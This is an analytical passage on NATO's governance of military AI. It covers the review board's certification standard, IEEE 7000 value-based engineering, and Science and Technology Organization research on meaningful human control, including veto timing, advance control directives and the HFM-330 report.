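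In July 2020 the STO began SAS-160, a broader study of the ethics of disruptive technologies in general. The project aimed to build a framework, the "ELM Tree", for considering the ethical, legal and moral issues that new technologies raise for NATO's operational advantage. It planned historical assessments, case studies and scenarios. It started from the premise that ethical issues constrain military advantage, whereas the AI principles present ethical commitments as a help to adoption.

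### The review board and its certification standard

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is responsible for translating the principles into "user-friendly" standards and best practices for developers, according to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*. These would be a common baseline for quality controls and for reducing risk. The board also aims to build trust among the public, innovators and military users. Each member country appoints a national nominee to the board, which also serves as a forum for the Allies.

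The board's most concrete project was a certification standard, which it began work on in 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The standard was to cover data projects as well as AI, include quality controls, and help companies and institutions across the alliance check that new projects comply with international law and NATO's values.

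Eleven months was a short time to write a certification standard. The STO's groups had found testing to be the weak point, and the failure-rate example suggests why a single standard is hard to write. Three thousand trials might be excessive for software that sorts office mail and far too few for software that helps choose targets. A standard can avoid this problem by certifying the developer's process, for instance by requiring that someone defined the system's use, ran suitable tests and kept records. Such a standard is quicker to write and easier to apply across many kinds of AI, but a system developed through a sound process can still perform badly.

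Slides from NATO (2024), dated 28 May, describe the board's task as producing "standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices", which adds assessments and toolkits to the aims of 2022. The board may have finished the certification standard and added other products, or it may have moved towards tools that developers use to assess themselves. The slides do not show which. The difference matters to an army buying software, because a self-assessment depends on the developer's honesty, whereas a certificate records an outside authority's judgement.

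Yvonne Hofstetter, Germany's representative on the board, has promoted a process-based approach called value-based engineering, including in a lecture for the STO. It follows IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE. A design team first describes the system, its setting and everyone it could affect. It then asks those people, or their representatives, what benefits and harms they expect, ranks the values at stake, and turns those values into requirements that engineers can build and check. The team records its reasons along the way.

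For the drone software, one such value might be the safety of civilians. The team could derive from it a testable requirement that the software mark a vehicle as "uncertain" whenever the picture quality falls below a set level. The method links an abstract principle to a particular test, which NATO's published principles do not do by themselves.

*Wie KI Innere Führung lernt* (Hofstetter, 2022) applies the IEEE 7000 standard to GhostPlay, a project on decision support for high-intensity military operations, funded by a research centre of the German armed forces. The title means "How AI learns *Innere Führung*" and refers to the German forces' doctrine that soldiers remain citizens bound by law and conscience. Hofstetter was responsible for the IEEE 7000 process in GhostPlay and also founded and helps run a company, 21strategies, so the study is an insider's account, not an independent evaluation.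 It is a useful example of the method in a real defence project. Researchers would have to compare systems designed with and without the method to find out whether it makes them safer.

IEEE 7000 does not solve the measurement problem that the STO's groups encountered, either. Its process can produce a requirement that the software rarely mistake a bus for a military truck, and a record of who asked for it. Testers must still decide what error rate is acceptable and then collect several thousand suitable pictures of buses to measure it.

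## Research on meaningful human control of AI systems

A certificate can record how often drone software mistakes a bus for a truck, but it cannot guarantee that an analyst will notice the mistake in time to stop a strike. That depends on people as well as software, and falls under the principles of governability and responsibility. The STO's Human Factors and Medicine panel has worked on this problem since before NATO had an AI strategy.

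### How the definition came about

HFM-247 (2014–2018) studied teams of people and autonomous machines. For example, a soldier might steer a robot by hand through a village and let it drive itself on an open road. Such arrangements make it unclear who is in charge at a given moment, and the group identified human control as needing more research.

A small exploratory team, HFM-ET-178 (2018–2019), studied meaningful human control. Its members came from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and defence or applied research institutes in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, according to slides by Jurriaan van Diggelen (2019), *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*. Van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, chaired the STO's later groups on human control.

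Campaigners against autonomous weapons had made "meaningful human control" a popular phrase some years earlier. Governments at the UN agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but they did not agree on what control involves. The slides set out two opposing positions. One is that battle is too fast for people, so armed forces need autonomous AI, which might even make war more humane. The other is that people must control each attack, and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this.

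The team's working definition does not settle that dispute. Under this definition, people have meaningful human control when they can make informed choices in sufficient time to influence an AI-based system, and so bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, now or later.

The definition does not require a person to approve every action or to use their control well. Under it, a commander who understands a system and has plenty of time to decide has full control of it even when ordering an unlawful attack. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding account in 2018. On their view, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The STO's definition is easier to test because an experimenter can time a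 decision but would find it much harder to measure whether a machine responds to moral reasons.

### An operator with 20 seconds

In one scenario from van Diggelen's slides, a ship's crew notices small boats approaching. Some are probably fishing boats, but a fast one is probably an attack craft. A helicopter and what may be a small drone are also in the area. The crew has too much information and very little time.

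The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the ship's defensive software identifies the fast boat as an attacker and will open fire in 20 seconds unless an operator presses a veto button. The operator needs 35 seconds to check the warning by comparing the boat's radar track with a camera image and finding out whether the boat answered a radio call.

The veto button works, so the operator has the power to prevent the attack. The information needed for a good decision is available on board. The condition that fails is time, by 15 seconds. The operator could still press the button within 20 seconds, but only by guessing, and then the choice would not be informed. The operator has control only if all three conditions hold at once:

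time to notice + time to check + time to act ≤ time left before the effect.

Reversing the default, so that the gun fires only if the operator approves, protects a fisherman in a fast boat but does not give the operator control. If the boat is an attacker, the operator cannot approve the shot in time to save the ship. The definition covers bringing about wanted effects as well as preventing unwanted ones, and the new default only shifts the risk from the fisherman to the crew when the operator makes no choice.

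An earlier warning would help more. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers about 20.6 metres a second. If the crew must stop it before it comes within 500 metres, a warning at 900 metres leaves about 20 seconds, and one at 1,450 metres leaves about 46, which is enough for the check. But more fishing boats will cross the outer line and trigger warnings, and a single operator needs 70 seconds to check two that arrive together. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025), which describes five ways of dividing work between people and machines, makes the general point that control requires people with attention to spare and systems that behave predictably.

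In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) treat both opacity and time pressure as threats to control. More time does not help an operator who cannot find out what a system's warning is based on.

### Limits set beforehand

The captain can also make some of the choices before the ship reaches the strait, with hours rather than seconds to think. With a legal adviser, the captain might allow the software to fire without approval only inside a marked area, during the two-hour passage, and at boats that exceed 35 knots and have ignored two radio warnings. Outside those limits, the gun would not fire until someone approved the shot.

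Setting limits in advance restores control only if the captain can foresee what the software will do within them. If fishermen in the strait often drive fast boats and rarely carry radios, the captain, despite deciding early enough, has unknowingly authorised attacks on them. Such limits therefore depend on good testing and local knowledge, and on someone with the authority to withdraw them when conditions change.

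*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) developed this idea into a formal proposal. Kate Devitt contributed to HFM-322, a workshop on human control that the STO held in Berlin from 25 to 27 October 2021. The workshop opened four days after NATO's ministers adopted the AI strategy, so its discussions could not have informed the principles.

Devitt bases the "advance control directive" on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. It would set out in advance what an autonomous system may do and who is responsible for it. This would suit operations that are too fast for human judgement or so slow that nobody could keep concentrating. Devitt cites research linking boredom and low engagement to mind wandering and withdrawal of effort, and suggests simulating the system at different speeds before an operation.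 For example, the captain could rehearse the 20-second attack in slow motion and see which limits would have spared the fisherman.

The medical comparison is weakest on consent. Patients who sign a directive accept risks to themselves, while a captain who signs one mostly imposes risks on other people, who have no say in it. An advance control directive can establish who made a decision and when, but not whether the captain was entitled to make it.

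### Two objections

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks governments should put less effort into debating bans and more into certification. Cummings doubts that a person at the end of the process makes an attack safer, because people identify targets poorly under stress. On this view, armed forces should have to show that an autonomous weapon performs better than people in similar circumstances before anyone uses it.

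The history of air defence gives this argument some support. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. People made the decision to fire and had several minutes to do so, but human approval did not prevent the mistake. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's combat system had recorded it climbing.

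Certification does not remove the need for control, however. Someone still has to notice when the ship enters conditions that the testers didn't try, and decide how many wrongly attacked fishing boats are acceptable. An average error rate can hide how the mistakes are distributed, since a weapon that makes half as many as a human crew might make them all against one kind of boat. Certification is better understood as a form of control that people exercise early, like the captain's limits, and people similarly need a way to change it later.

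Daniele Amoroso, a scholar of international law, objected that the content of human control is mainly a normative question. Researchers can find out by experiment what an operator can do in 20 seconds, but not how much control people ought to have over an attack, because this depends on why control matters.

There are at least three reasons to want meaningful human control. A person may catch a machine's errors, someone must be answerable if an attack breaks the law, and many people believe that only a moral agent should decide to kill. Each reason requires a different kind of control. If the purpose is to catch errors, an operator who adds nothing of value can be removed. If the purpose is accountability, it may be enough for a captain to have set the limits the day before. But if a moral agent must make each decision to kill, neither a perfect safety record nor a carefully written directive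 is enough, because no person considered the individual who died.

The objection is right about the word "meaningful", because the STO's definition requires "sufficient" time and an "informed" choice, and someone must decide what counts as either. But this does not make the research pointless. If governments agreed that a person must be able to veto every attack on a crewed boat, only experiments could show that the 20-second veto button does not give a person that ability. Without them, a navy could install the button and report that it had complied.

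### The HFM-330 report

The research task group HFM-330 studied meaningful human control for four years. Its report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), is the fullest statement of the STO's position. The report is dated December 2025. The STO released it publicly on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

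The group found broad agreement that people should keep meaningful control on future battlefields, but different views of what this means in practice. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, it concluded that human control has to be understood within a complex socio-technical system of people, organisations and equipment, rather than as a simple attribute of a machine. A manufacturer therefore cannot sell a weapon with human control built in. For example, a navy could put identical software on two ships and have control on only one of them, because the operator there watches one screen while the operator on the other ship watches four.

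NATO STO distinguishes three dimensions of control. People can exercise it in real time or beforehand, alone or with others, and directly or indirectly. An operator with a veto button has direct control, alone and in real time. A captain and a legal adviser who set the limits beforehand share control. Indirect control might mean deciding which training pictures the developer uses, or how many hours an operator may spend on watch.

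One of the report's scenarios involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel. Radio signals often fail underground, so an operator who was supposed to approve each shot could lose contact once the robot turned a corner. The commander would have to either set limits in advance, such as a rule that the robot may not fire after losing contact, or keep it out of the tunnel.

The group also separated AI into planning, search and control algorithms, deep learning, generative AI and distributed AI. Some of these are more predictable than others. An engineer can often trace why a planning algorithm chose a route, which is rarely possible with deep learning. Generative models can produce outputs that no one listed in advance. With distributed AI, each drone in a swarm might stay within its own limits while the swarm does something its commander did not intend. A commander who relies on prior control therefore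 needs tighter limits for some kinds of AI than for others.

The report offers 17 methods for putting human control into practice and uses a "bow-tie" model with several levels. A bow-tie diagram, used in safety engineering, shows an unwanted event in the middle, its causes and the barriers against them on the left, and its consequences and the measures that limit them on the right. For the ship, the event might be an attack on a fishing boat. Better training data and a longer warning would go on the left, and a rescue boat and an investigation on the right. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, extended the model from people and AI-based systems to the society and environment around them. Their co-authors included van Diggelen and other organisers of the Berlin workshop, so the chapter and the STO's report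 are not independent support for the model.

Treating control as a property of a whole system is realistic, but it makes the responsibility principle harder to apply. If a developer, a tester, a captain and an operator each control part of what the gun does, each can blame the others when it kills a fisherman. The operator had too little time, the captain relied on the tests, and the testers never tried the gun in a strait full of fast fishing boats. Naming a person in advance for each decision solves this only if that person has the time and knowledge to make the decision. Otherwise the operator will take the blame for a choice that nobody could have made in 20 seconds.

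### Control over a system's lifetime

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a British-sponsored paper that does not represent British policy, builds on HFM-330's work. It treats human involvement as something to plan from the time a system is conceived, in a form that depends on the system and its use. The reasons for involving people include performance, resilience, safety, legality and the ethical commitments of the organisations and states concerned. Designers then divide functions between people and AI to meet these aims.

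The aims can conflict. On the ship, the fastest defence might exclude the operator, while a legal adviser might insist that a human check every target. A lifecycle approach helps designers find the conflict early, though it does not remove it. A designer who learns of the 35-second check before choosing the sensors can buy ones with a longer range. If the navy discovers the problem at sea, it can only accept the risk or switch the software off.

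The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of van Diggelen's work describes a similar approach, in which human control guides analysis, design and evaluation. It presents the proposed methods as a first step towards more detailed standards, without which a principle of human control has little effect.

The STO presented the lifecycle paper at HFM-377, a symposium on human control in information warfare. According to the programme (NATO STO, 2024), the symposium took place in Amsterdam on 21 and 22 October 2024, and its session on advanced AI included a talk on evaluating large language models for defence. About 180 people took part.

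The definition is harder to apply to information warfare because the effects of such warfare are often slow and hard to see. Suppose software drafts 2,000 replies an hour to hostile propaganda and an officer needs 35 seconds to check each one. One officer can check about 100 an hour, so the unit needs 20 officers working without breaks. They might still approve 2,000 individually harmless messages that together convince people that a government is flooding their discussions with automated posts. No decision about a single message could have prevented that, so someone would have had to make an informed choice about the campaign as a whole.

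NATO STO warned in the symposium's executive summary against letting human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, become "the first victim of speed (again)". Developers in a hurry can easily skip user trials, because the software will run without them. Three months before the symposium, NATO had called in its revised strategy for the use of generative AI "as soon as possible". The two positions are compatible if armed forces pay for user trials from the start, and the summary recommends that industry, researchers and governments develop funding schemes together.

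### How much rests on experiment

Most of the STO's conclusions about human control rest on expert judgement. HFM-ET-178's definition is a proposal that may or may not be useful, but no experiment could prove it. The Berlin and Amsterdam events were meetings. The three dimensions of control and the bow-tie model are ways of organising a problem, and even a sensible one can lead to designs that fail.

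The strongest experimental results concern human attention, and many are much older than this line of work. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock-like dial for rare jumps of its pointer, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour. This is good evidence against having one person watch for rare errors all day, but it does not show that any of the newer methods gives people better control. As Devitt notes, simulation research has largely studied attention and action in real time, so there is less evidence for prior control than for the veto button.

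NATO STO called in the same summary for "robust evaluation metrics" for human control, five years after van Diggelen had presented the definition in public. A simple metric is possible for the ship. Let t be the time an operator has, and let

C(t) = P(veto | the warning is wrong) − P(veto | the warning is right).

If operators given 60 seconds veto 90 per cent of wrong warnings and 10 per cent of right ones, C is 0.8. If operators given 20 seconds veto half of each, C is zero, because their vetoes are no better than chance. These figures are invented, but a laboratory could measure real ones in a few weeks with a simulator and some trained crews. The metric would not cover the captain's limits or the developer's choices, which are harder to test because their effects may appear months later and in only a few cases.

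### Human control and governability

NATO's governability principle calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and a way to stop a misbehaving system. The ship's veto button arguably provides both. The STO's definition of meaningful human control is stricter because it requires enough time for an informed choice, which the button does not provide.

The governability principle is also mainly about systems that go wrong. Software designed to fire at every fast boat that ignores two warnings is working as intended even when the boat belongs to a fisherman without a radio. The STO's definition of control covers any effect that people want to prevent, whether or not the software has malfunctioned. Governability is stricter in another respect, because it requires users to keep to a system's intended functions. Under the STO's definition, a crew could have complete control of software that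 it was using for a purpose nobody had tested.

The stricter wording was public two years before NATO's strategy, but the drafters had a political reason not to adopt it. "Meaningful human control" was the language of campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to negotiate a binding treaty to preserve human control over the use of force. The United States had its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in a 2012 directive. Because the strategy needed every Ally's consent, it was more likely to use "appropriate" than "meaningful". HFM-330 worked from the text the Allies had agreed, and its report has a section on how human control relates to NATO's principles.
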